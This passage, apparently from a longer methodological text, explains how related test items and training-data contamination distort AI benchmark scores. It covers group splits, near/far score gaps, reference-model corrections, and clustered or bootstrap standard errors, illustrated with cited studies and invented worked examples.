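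Sometimes a recorded group is too large to keep on one side of the split. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) splits a set of 500 coding tasks by repository, but one repository supplies 231 of them. The researchers divided that repository's tasks between training and test and kept the other eleven repositories whole. Of the 109 test tasks, 47 come from the divided repository and 62 from repositories that are absent from training. Only the 62 measure how well the model handles new repositories, so it is better to report the two groups' scores separately than to average them.

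Before giving up data to keep related items together, it also helps to check whether the recorded relation matters. Templates explained most of the variation in success on GSM-Symbolic, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Qiu found that repositories explained only about 3% of the variation for a typical system. This suggests that repositories matter less, but it doesn't prove that training on a repository is harmless. If such training helped equally on every repository, the differences between repositories would stay small.

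Some relations between items are never recorded. Criminals often build fake websites from ready-made kits, and two pages from one kit are related in much the same way as two items from one template. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) usually could not tell which kit a page came from, so they compared the pages' content and dropped test pages that were too similar to any training page. The remaining test pages are probably more unusual than the ones people come across.

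For language models, the most important relation to infer is a shared solution method. Embeddings make the search fast, but they can place two train puzzles with different solutions close together, and a train puzzle far from a water pipe puzzle with the same solution. In the MuSR experiments, training on texts with similar embeddings gave no gain unless the texts were true duplicates. A language model can judge the pairs more carefully, but the one Spiesberger and colleagues used still missed some duplicates and accepted some pairs that weren't duplicates.

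False edges can do far more damage than missing ones. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs. If a judge compared them all and wrongly accepted 0.2%, it would add about 1,000 false edges, giving each item two on average. If these were scattered at random, they would join about 80% of the items into one component, even if no two items were really related. A missing edge matters less in a group whose members are all related to each other, because the other edges usually hold the group together. If five items share a template and a judge misses 30% of related pairs, the chance that it misses all four edges of a given item is only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But if an item has only one relative and the judge misses that edge, no other edge keeps the pair together.

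A sensible compromise is to build the components from recorded relations and use inferred ones only in step 5, where a false match removes one item instead of merging two groups. This suggestion is based on the arithmetic and doesn't appear to have been tested in any published benchmark.

### Scores under both splits

Few AI benchmarks report results for a random split and a group split side by side. Szolnoki and Antal do. Their benchmark has about 30,600 pieces of Java code from more than 700 projects, and a model must say which contain a security flaw. They trained four models on each split and scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms:

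| Model | F1, random split | F1, split by project |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 |

Every model scored 9 to 42 points lower on unfamiliar projects. The random split also poorly predicted the models' ranking on those projects, where CodeBERT fell from second place to last.

CodeBERT scores zero on new projects because it never gives any code a probability above 0.5, the cut-off for flagging a flaw. It still ranks code from most to least suspicious about as well as UniXcoder does. On a score that depends only on this ranking, Szolnoki and Antal report 0.347 for CodeBERT and 0.346 for UniXcoder on the project split. Part of the fall in F1 therefore comes from a cut-off that no longer suits the new projects, which someone could adjust with a few examples from each project.

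A smaller effect can still change a ranking. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked eight language models to summarise the feeling of each of 17,100 sentences in emojis, so each sentence appears in eight rows of the data. Splitting the data without keeping those rows together raised the score by 3.1 points and changed which system ranked first.

The size of the effect also depends on the method being tested. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) sorts purchase records into categories and compares a random split with a group split, which keeps identical descriptions together. On one dataset, a program that copies the category of the most similar training record lost 8.6 points under the group split, while a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4. A baseline that always gives the most common category barely changed, as expected, because it ignores the text. Readers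 therefore can't correct a published score from a random split by subtracting a standard amount. The group split still left near-duplicates and shared brand names in both the training and test sets.

The source of the test labels can matter as much as the split. Lobandi and colleagues first kept near-duplicates of their test photographs out of the training data, then put them back, which gave 37% of the test photographs a near-duplicate in training. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against human labels, but by 3.0 points against labels from a model. The training labels came from a model too, so a classifier that memorised a photograph also memorised that model's mistakes, and repeating them raised its score when the test labels came from a model.

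In the same benchmark, removing training photographs from the same web page as a test photograph lowered accuracy by 0.7 points under human labels. The smaller training set probably accounts for little of this, since accuracy hardly improved after the classifier had a quarter of the training groups. The groups had been based on visual similarity alone, but a shared web page seems to have helped the classifier more than a near-identical picture did.

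## What a score gap means when the training data are hidden

Lobandi and colleagues could remove photographs from the training data and retrain their classifier. Most people who test a language model can't do that, and many can't see the training data. They can still calculate a split gap, which is the score on items with relatives in the training data (near items) minus the score on items without them (far items). What the gap means depends on how they know which items are near.

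### Three levels of access

An evaluator who trains the model can enforce a group split. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small models on nine of ten tasks, leaving out each task in turn, and tested them on all ten. The T5 models did well on the tasks they had trained on and much worse on the one left out. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because every task was included in some training runs and left out of another. *LeakScale* ruled out difficulty in the same way by swapping the exposed and unexposed halves.

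*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) also uses control over training. It adds known test items to the training data to learn what memorisation looks like in the model's output. To estimate the score the model would have had without contamination, it combines this with a prediction of which items the model would have solved anyway.

Few evaluators control all of a model's training, though, because most start from a model that someone else has pretrained. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) continues training one model in two runs that differ only in whether they include test items. The original model may already have been trained on the benchmark, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional exposure. A developer's own checks have the same limit. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535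 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, but this check can't detect relatives of the benchmark items in any other training data.

If the training data are public but the model is finished, the evaluator can only sort the test items afterwards. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, did this for 13 benchmarks and seven models by searching for text shared with the training data. Their measure, the estimated performance gain, is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the far items. If a share p of the items is near, it equals

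p × near + (1 − p) × far − far = p × (near − far).

If the gap is 12 points and a tenth of the items are near, the estimated gain is 1.2 points, which is how much the published score would fall without the near items. The gain can be small even when the gap is large.

Sorting items afterwards gives only a correlation, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data, so a model would probably do better on problems with duplicates even if the duplicates had no effect. Singh and colleagues may add to this problem by preferring matching rules that produce a larger estimated gain, because a rule that happened to separate easy items from hard ones would also produce a larger estimate.

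If the training data are secret, only items from new templates, authors and sources can serve as the far group. The published benchmark serves as the near group, on the assumption that the model trained on it or on something like it.

| Access | Far items | What a gap can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator trains the model | Items whose relatives the evaluator kept out | The effect of those relatives, if near and far items are comparable |
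| The training data are public | Items for which a search found no relatives | That the model does better on items with known relatives |
| The training data are secret | New items from new templates, authors and sources | That the model does better on the published items than on the new ones |

### Other reasons for a gap

New items are often harder than old ones, even when their writers try to match the difficulty. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible ending to a short passage, and the wrong endings are designed to fool it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that models they treat as clean scored about 21 points lower on a paraphrased version than on the original. Paraphrasing had made the items harder for every model, and their gap was as large as that of models deliberately trained on the test.

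An unfamiliar format can also lower the score on new items. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested pretrained models on a benchmark of clinical decisions. The models did poorly at first, but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practising on the benchmark's own questions with almost no answers provided. Much of the low initial score therefore reflected unfamiliarity with the task.

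Leaked answers can even lower a model's score if their format differs from the test's. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained a small model on 100 science questions from ARC-Challenge, with each answer given as a letter. The test showed no letters and counted the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points because the model had learned to favour the first option. When they leaked the answer text instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to questions they hadn't leaked.

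Mistakes about which items are related can make the gap too small or too large. Suppose a model scores 82% on 200 near items and 70% on 100 far ones. If the search misses the relatives of 60 typical near items, these join the far group, whose score becomes

(100 × 70 + 60 × 82) / 160 = 74.5%.

The gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.5. But if the search mostly misses the relatives of hard items, more hard items end up in the far group, and the gap may widen.

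Finally, the model may have learned a real skill that works only on familiar kinds of problem. The gap then correctly shows a limit of the model, even if it memorised no answers. Changing the numbers in a near item can help separate these cases, because a memorised answer will usually be wrong for the new numbers, while a learned method should still work.

### Subtracting the gap of a clean model

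One way to allow for differences in difficulty is to give the same items to a reference model known to be clean. The scores here are invented, and sampling error is left for later:

| | Near items | Far items | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 82% | 70% | 12 | 1.52 − 0.85 = 0.67 |
| Reference model | 64% | 60% | 4 | 0.58 − 0.41 = 0.17 |
| Difference | | | 8 | 0.50 |

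The near items seem somewhat easier, since even the clean model scores 4 points higher on them. If the target also gained 4 points from this, it would score 74% on near items without exposure, and exposure would account for the other 8 points. If the two models' gains were instead equal in log-odds, the target's expected score would be 73.4%, and exposure would account for 8.6 points.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

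1. The reference model trained on no relatives of the near items.
2. Without exposure, the target's gap would equal the reference's, on whichever scale the researcher uses.
3. Exposure didn't help the target with the far items.

If the third assumption is wrong, the calculation understates the effect. Suppose training on the near items' relatives also raised the far score from 65% to 70%. Without exposure, the target would have scored 69% on near items, so the true effect on them is 13 points instead of 8.

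The second assumption is doubtful when the models differ a lot in ability. Suppose the target scored 98% and 94%. Its gap would be 4 points, the same as the reference's, so the difference between the two gaps would be zero. But on the log-odds scale, the target's gap would be 1.14 and the difference would be 0.97, about twice that in the original example. When scores are near 100%, the choice of scale can therefore determine whether there appears to be an effect.

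The Rasch model gives a reason to prefer log-odds. When we subtract the log-odds of success on two items for the same AI model, its ability cancels, leaving only the difference in the items' difficulty. The cancellation is exact for single items but only approximate for average scores over items of mixed difficulty. It also fails if some items are easier for one AI model for reasons other than overall ability.

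A weak reference model causes the opposite problem. On questions with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25% on both groups, however much they differ in difficulty. Its gap is therefore close to zero, so subtracting it doesn't correct for difficulty, and the researcher may attribute the target's whole gap to exposure.

Strong, clean reference models are hard to find. Xiao and Cheng compared the training cutoffs of 12 models with the release dates of 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K in that set was positive or negative depending on how the items were weighted.

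They therefore compared original items with paraphrases, using older Llama 2 models as the reference. The two sets of items gave almost the same ranking of 47 public models (rank correlation 0.997). They conclude that contamination mostly raises all scores together and rarely changes the order. But their method can't detect contamination that all the models share, so it can't distinguish this from little contamination of any kind, which would also leave the ranking almost unchanged. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the ranking is reliable than that scores are inflated.

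Opoku and Banahene do without a clean model by writing a private set of control questions, each in several wordings. The same model's score gap between these wordings estimates how much rewording matters when the model hasn't seen the questions. They then allow for a difference of up to a stated amount between the private questions and the benchmark.

We can make the same allowance in the invented example. If the target's gap without exposure could be up to 3 points above or below the reference's 4, exposure accounts for 5 to 11 points of the target's 12-point gap. Exposure would have no effect only if the target's gap without exposure were the full 12 points, three times the reference's.

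### A gap of zero

In the MuSR experiments, training on half of the mysteries raised scores on both halves by almost the same amount, so the gap between them was close to zero. A gap can also miss contamination when the supposedly far items are rewordings of the near ones.

Opoku and Banahene measured how much such a test misses. They trained four small models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions, then tested them on that wording and on new wordings. Relative to 100 questions they hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on the new wordings. A comparison of the two wordings would show only the 6-point difference. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the gap would be about −3 points, although the leak had raised accuracy on the original wording by 18 points.

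Training made some of the models worse at questions outside the leaked set, and in one run accuracy on those questions fell by 34 points. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from lower accuracy on those questions rather than higher accuracy on the leaked ones. The models were also small and the leak was concentrated, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a commercial model gains from leaks scattered across web pages.

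On ARC-Challenge, leaking the answer texts added 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, leaving a gap of −2. The rewording changed the question but not the four options, so recognising the right option's text was enough to answer both versions. Scores were also at or near the maximum, with 100 of 100 original questions and 98 of 100 reworded ones correct. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, the leak still added 24 points.

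A test may also be too insensitive to detect a real gap. The rule for declaring an effect requires it to remain after allowing for ordinary differences in wording. With 200 test questions and the available control questions, the rule would detect a ten-point advantage in only 5% of tests on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. The five open models tested showed no such advantage, but with this much uncertainty, the result rules out only very large advantages.

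### What a private test leaves open

Writing new items and keeping them private only partly solves the problem of access because, as Angulo and colleagues point out, it prevents only direct exposure to the items. To decide whether a leak counts as direct exposure, they ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Training on a paraphrase of an item therefore counts, but having already read the published case report behind a private genetics question does not.

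To check for dependence on familiar patterns, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing changes, such as new names and numbers, before the test that leave the skill being tested the same. The evaluator then reports scores on the original and changed items. Angulo and colleagues treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence of this dependence, but not proof.

It is less clear whether other people can apply these categories consistently. Two outside coders read 41 documents, including developers' reports on their models and papers that introduce benchmarks, and recorded what each document disclosed about contamination and testing conditions. Agreement is given as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa between the two coders ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight questions, with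 a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated some documents, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

The questions about source material and familiar patterns both had a kappa of 0.00, even though the coders gave the same answer for 79% of the documents on each question. The shared answer was nearly always that the document didn't address the issue, and kappa was low partly because it gives little weight to agreement on such a common answer. We therefore don't know whether coders would agree about documents that do describe these controls.

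Agreement on answers found during the test was poor for a better reason, which is that the coders often disagreed about whether the category applied at all. These problems limit the scheme's use for comparing published reports, but they don't undermine the point about private tests, which doesn't depend on the coding.

The same point applies to a more ambitious proposal by Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. They want to publish benchmarks in an encoded form that models can answer but not learn from. They argue that private tests are hard for others to verify and that constantly refreshed tests make progress hard to track. Encoding might avoid both problems, but it would protect only the items, not the sources or patterns behind them.

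### New items on old templates

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known test of whether models rely on familiar patterns. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built it by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 variants of each. They reported that scores dropped consistently across 25 models and took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models without treating variants of the same question as independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and after controlling for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. Five of the eight also lost significance under each of four other prompt formats, some of which asked the model to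 write code. The models without significant changes may still have been affected, but the original conclusion was too broad.

A drop on new variants may therefore mean that they are harder, and the lack of a drop doesn't rule out leakage. Each variant shares a template with a public question, so a model that has learned the template can do well on both. To test performance on unfamiliar templates, the researcher needs new templates as well as new items.

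GSM-Symbolic is also too easy for many newer models. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90%, which leaves little room to compare them. The newer models that *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, although its larger numbers could have contributed.

A more recent test, *A2RBench* (2026), has 1,054 abstract reasoning tasks, some original and some generated as variants. It compares 14 models' scores on the original tasks and the variants, and also measures how much accuracy falls when unfamiliar symbols replace familiar ones. A separate comparison of models including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 uses only the 108 original tasks, so it doesn't show the gap between their scores on originals and variants. Current coding agents score 13 to 16 points lower on the modified software tasks described earlier,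 but it is again unclear whether a difference in difficulty explains some of the drop.

New problems from new authors are further from the training data. GSM1k contains newly written arithmetic problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Opoku and Banahene put the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k for any model family at 8%, while Al-Lawati and colleagues give 13%. Some families' scores hardly dropped. But because the two sets are so similar, a model trained on that kind of problem may do well on both.

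### When developers train on common tasks

Developers often train on problems that resemble a benchmark without using its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the test itself. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive the evaluation.

Developers can reasonably object to that description. If many customers want help with database queries, training on thousands of such queries improves the product. A test on similar queries meets the match condition, so it gives the right estimate for those customers. The training also isn't leakage as defined at the start, because the model will have the same preparation when customers use it.

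If a model was trained on tasks like those in a benchmark, its score shows how well it handles that kind of task, but not that it reasons better in general. This matters most when people compare it with a model that had no such training.

Wang and Heckel tested how much of the difference between models comes from practice. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra math training scored an average of 27 points higher than the original model. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on the benchmark, first on one solved example and then on the other questions without their answers, rewarding it in the second stage for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After that, the average lead almost disappeared, although models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output kept an advantage.

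Wang and Heckel tested whether this practice only made the models memorise particular questions by training them on half of a benchmark and testing them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models probably didn't just memorise individual questions. But as in the MuSR experiments, this doesn't show that the gain would extend to a different benchmark.

Giving every model the same practice is a fair way to compare what they can learn, but a customer who will use a model as released needs its score without the extra practice. That customer can use both the near and far scores. If 80% of a company's tasks are of a familiar kind, the target model in the invented example should solve about 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 70 = 79.6% of all the company's tasks, provided the near score comes from practice that helps with new tasks of the same kind and not from memorised answers.

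## How many independent groups a benchmark contains

The test set of a group split may contain few templates even when it contains many items. Suppose a benchmark has 50 templates with 20 items each, and a researcher holds out ten templates, or 200 items. A model will probably either solve most of a template's 20 items or fail most of them. The score therefore depends heavily on which ten templates the researcher held out, and an error bar that treats the 200 items as independent will be too short.

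### The clustered standard error

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the true average, given the chance involved in choosing the items. For n independent items and accuracy p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for items that come in groups:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ).

Here s_ic is the score on item i of group c (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of different items in the same group, counting each pair twice. A pair increases the sum if the model solved both items or neither, and decreases it if the model solved only one.

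For example, a benchmark might have four items, two from each of two templates, and a model might solve both items from one template and neither from the other. The ordinary SE² is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The second term is 4 × 0.25/16 = 0.0625, so the total is 0.125. Two independent items would give the same figure, 0.25/2, because the second item from each template added no information.

If every group has m items, and any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the formula reduces on average to the ordinary variance multiplied by

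design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if results for items in the same group are no more alike than results for unrelated items, and 1 if a model solves either all or none of each template's items. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that the average group size can reasonably be used for m when group sizes differ.

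With 1,000 items in 50 templates of 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. For a model with 50% accuracy:

| | Items treated as independent | Templates taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 1,000 | 149 |
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 95% interval | 47% to 53% | 42% to 58% |
| Smallest detectable gap between 25 near and 25 far templates | 8.9 points | 22.9 points |

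The last row follows Miller's convention for planning a test, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both targets, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Each half of the benchmark has 500 items, so the standard error of the split gap is 3.2 points if the items are independent and 8.2 points after accounting for the templates.

A gap of 23 points is much larger than the 3- to 7-point gaps that semantic duplicates produced in the MuSR experiment with less contamination. To detect a 7-point gap, this benchmark would need more than 500 templates.

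Generating more items per template would hardly help, because the effective number of items from 50 templates can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167. Ten times as many variants of each template would raise the effective number from 149 to 165, while doubling the number of templates would double it from 149.

The invented target model from earlier scored 82% on near items and 70% on far ones. If the 200 near and 100 far items are all independent, the 12-point gap has a standard error of 5.3 points and is just statistically significant. If each template produced five items, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 within each template, the standard error would be 7.9 points and the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 27 points, so the gap would no longer be significant.

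Subtracting the reference model's gap left 8 points attributed to exposure. Both models answered the same items, so the standard error should come from applying Miller's formula to the difference between their scores on each item. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the differences have the same design effect as the scores, the standard error is 8.4 points.

### Real benchmarks

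Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 reading passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 reading passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

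The design effect is the square of the ratio. For MGSM it is 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the worked example is realistic. The correction barely matters for RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage and a ρ of roughly 0.1.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It generates about 45 questions from each rule, and the average ρ across 30 models is 0.90. This reduces the effective sample to about 130 questions and widens the 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

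Grouping can matter even when ρ is tiny, if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, with about 859 questions each, and looked at differences between models with neighbouring ranks. The median ρ was only 0.001, but that still gives a design effect of 1.9. For one pair of models, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.

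Whether to apply that last correction depends on the claim. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) argues that researchers should adjust for groups only if they sampled whole groups or assigned a treatment to whole groups. Nobody drew MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects at random from a larger pool, and someone interested only in those subjects has no reason to widen the interval.

Qiu shows how easily differences in the mix of questions can be mistaken for clustering. MATH-500 has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. When Qiu drew whole combinations at random, the design effect predicted the extra spread in scores fairly well. But once every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time.

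A split gap always needs the correction, because the researcher labels items as near or far one whole template at a time. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) advise never using groups finer than the ones that received the treatment. In GSM-Symbolic, that means grouping by original question if the split was made by original question. Groups that are too fine produce many false alarms, while groups that are too coarse reduce precision and can also produce some false alarms if there are few of them.

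### When there are only a few groups

The clustered formula has to estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test set. If the model in the four-item example had solved one item in each template, the two terms would cancel and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object more broadly to intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of their simulations. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to a single point. In simulations with grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely for small datasets.

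Their Bayesian alternative assumes that each template has its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall accuracy θ. A second parameter d controls the scatter, with ρ = 1/(1 + d). The method draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad starting distributions, weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed numbers of correct answers across all templates, and resamples θ using those weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values form the interval. In the simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size.

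The simulation's design partly guarantees that result, because the data came from the model that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies that didn't match the starting distribution, and coverage stayed close to the target. But in the runs with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, they still drew d from the distribution that the method assumes. A real benchmark with a ρ of 0.9, like *DiagnosticIQ*, might fit that distribution less well.

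Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole templates at random from the test set, with repeats, recalculates the score each time and uses the spread of the results. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides it in a Python library that reads the output of common evaluation software. Qiu tested it by drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems in four ways:

| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
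|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The bootstrap is a big improvement, but its coverage is still too low with ten templates. Coverage was 53% with 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two repositories, and zero with tasks from a single repository, because there were no other repositories to resample.

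Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by taking ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples from both benchmarks. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was only 76% for ten templates. The value of ρ also varies between systems, so a value taken from other data suits a typical system better than an unusual one.

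MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for significance tests. It simulates data without the effect by randomly flipping the signs of whole groups' residuals, then checks how often a result as large as the real one appears. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which has 22 groups, the method raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The result was still significant, but a borderline result might not have been.

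Mandujano Reyes offers a mixed model that compares any number of language models at once and estimates separately how much results vary between groups and between questions within a group. The mixed model assumes that each group has the same effect on all the language models. If only one language model has an advantage on certain templates, the interval for the difference between it and another would be too narrow. Miller's formula for paired differences doesn't have this problem. Mandujano Reyes also warns that the fitting software can wrongly estimate the variation between groups as zero, so the output shows no sign of clustering.

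### Items with a template and an author

All these methods put each item in exactly one group. If items share templates and authors, two-way clustering adds up the variance from both:

variance = (grouped by template) + (grouped by author) − (grouped by template and author together).

The subtraction avoids counting pairs that share both a template and an author twice. Suppose 25 authors each wrote 40 of the 1,000 items, no author used the same template twice, and two items by the same author have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 6.7 for templates and 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9 for authors. No two items share both, so the last term is 1, and the total is 6.7 + 4.9 − 1 = 10.6. The effective sample falls from 149 to 94 items, and the standard error rises to 5.1 points.

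Using only the combinations of template and author as groups would be a mistake, because each combination contains a single item here. The design effect would be 1, so there would be no correction.

The subtraction in two-way clustering can make the estimated variance negative, and with three relations the formula has seven terms. The theory is also newer than the theory for single groups. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives conditions under which the estimate is reliable in large samples even when groups differ from each other. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) justifies the pigeonhole bootstrap for such data.

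When chains of relations join nearly all the items into one component, a researcher is left with a single group. Kojevnikov, Marmer and Song (2019), in *Limit Theorems for Network Dependent Random Variables*, avoid groups altogether. Their estimator uses the number of steps between two items in the network, d_ij:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j w(d_ij)(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

The weight w is 1 for an item paired with itself and 0 beyond a chosen distance. If templates are the only relation and direct relatives have a weight of 1, the estimator is essentially Miller's formula. In a chain, it can give less weight to items two or three steps apart and ignore those farther apart.

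Kojevnikov and colleagues developed the method for economic and social data, and applying it to benchmark items is an extrapolation. The method requires that correlation fade with distance and that the network not be so dense that most items are a few steps apart. Their suggested weights decline gradually, which doesn't suit plain templates. In the 1,000-item example, siblings would get a weight of 0.79, which would lower the standard error from 4.1 points to 3.7.

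A false edge could merge two large components when the graph is used to build a split, but in this formula it mostly adds products that average about zero. A missing edge leaves out a correlated pair, so the standard error is too small. Kojevnikov and colleagues show that this effect disappears in large networks if missing edges cut off few enough related pairs.

### A wider interval doesn't remove leakage

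Clustered standard errors and group splits both deal with related items, but they correct different errors. In the earlier benchmark of 100 templates with five items each, the model scored about 90% on a random split and 60% on a group split. With 100 test items and ρ = 0.3, the intervals would be roughly:

| | Score | Ordinary 95% interval | Clustered 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 84% to 96% | 83% to 97% |
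| Group split | 60% | 50% to 70% | 46% to 74% |

The correct score for new templates is 60%, and neither interval in the top row comes close to it. Clustering hardly changes that row, because a random test set seldom contains several items from one template. The siblings that raise the score are in the training data, which the standard error formula doesn't take into account. A larger random test set would only narrow the interval around 90%.

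The group split estimates the right quantity, but less precisely. With only 20 templates in the test set, even the clustered interval is probably a little too narrow. Adding unlimited new items from those 20 templates would reduce its margin of error only from 14 points to 12.
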